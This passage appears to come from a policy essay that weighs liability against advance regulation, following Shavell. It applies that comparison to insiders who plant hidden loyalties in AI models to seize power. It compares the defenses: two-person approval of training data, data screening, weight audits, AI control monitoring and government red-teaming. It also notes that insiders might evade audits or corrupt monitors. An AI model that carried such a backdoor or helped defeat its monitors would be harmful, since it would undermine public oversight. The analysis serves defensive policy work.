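The law can require precautions in advance or impose liability after harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that affect which approach works better: how much regulators know compared with private parties, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each approach costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), found that neither approach reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little about the risks and liability deters less when offenders can escape suit or can't pay.

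The case for acting in advance is unusually strong when insiders seek power, because they might escape suit by taking control of the government and could never pay for the harm. The usual argument for liability, that companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, is weaker here because a company may not know what its engineers have done. But checks in advance would be expensive, since every vendor would have to pay for them, including the great majority whose models have not been tampered with.

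The main measures differ in whom they can stop. Access controls, and a rule that two people must approve every change to the training data, work best against a lone engineer. Data screening and audits of the weights don't require a conspirator to confess, although a skilled insider may know how to evade them. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, which means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful actions. It can work even if every earlier test missed the loyalty, as long as the same insiders didn't corrupt the monitor. They want government teams to attack developers' systems to find weaknesses, and they doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough investment in any of these defenses. If three measures worked independently and each stopped half of all plots, they would cut a 20% chance of success to 2.5%, below the break-even point of 4.8%. If the chief executive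 could switch off all three, the chance would stay at 20%, so people outside the company should control at least some of the checks. When the beneficiary might be the president, those people should also be outside the executive branch, such as auditors who report to Congress.
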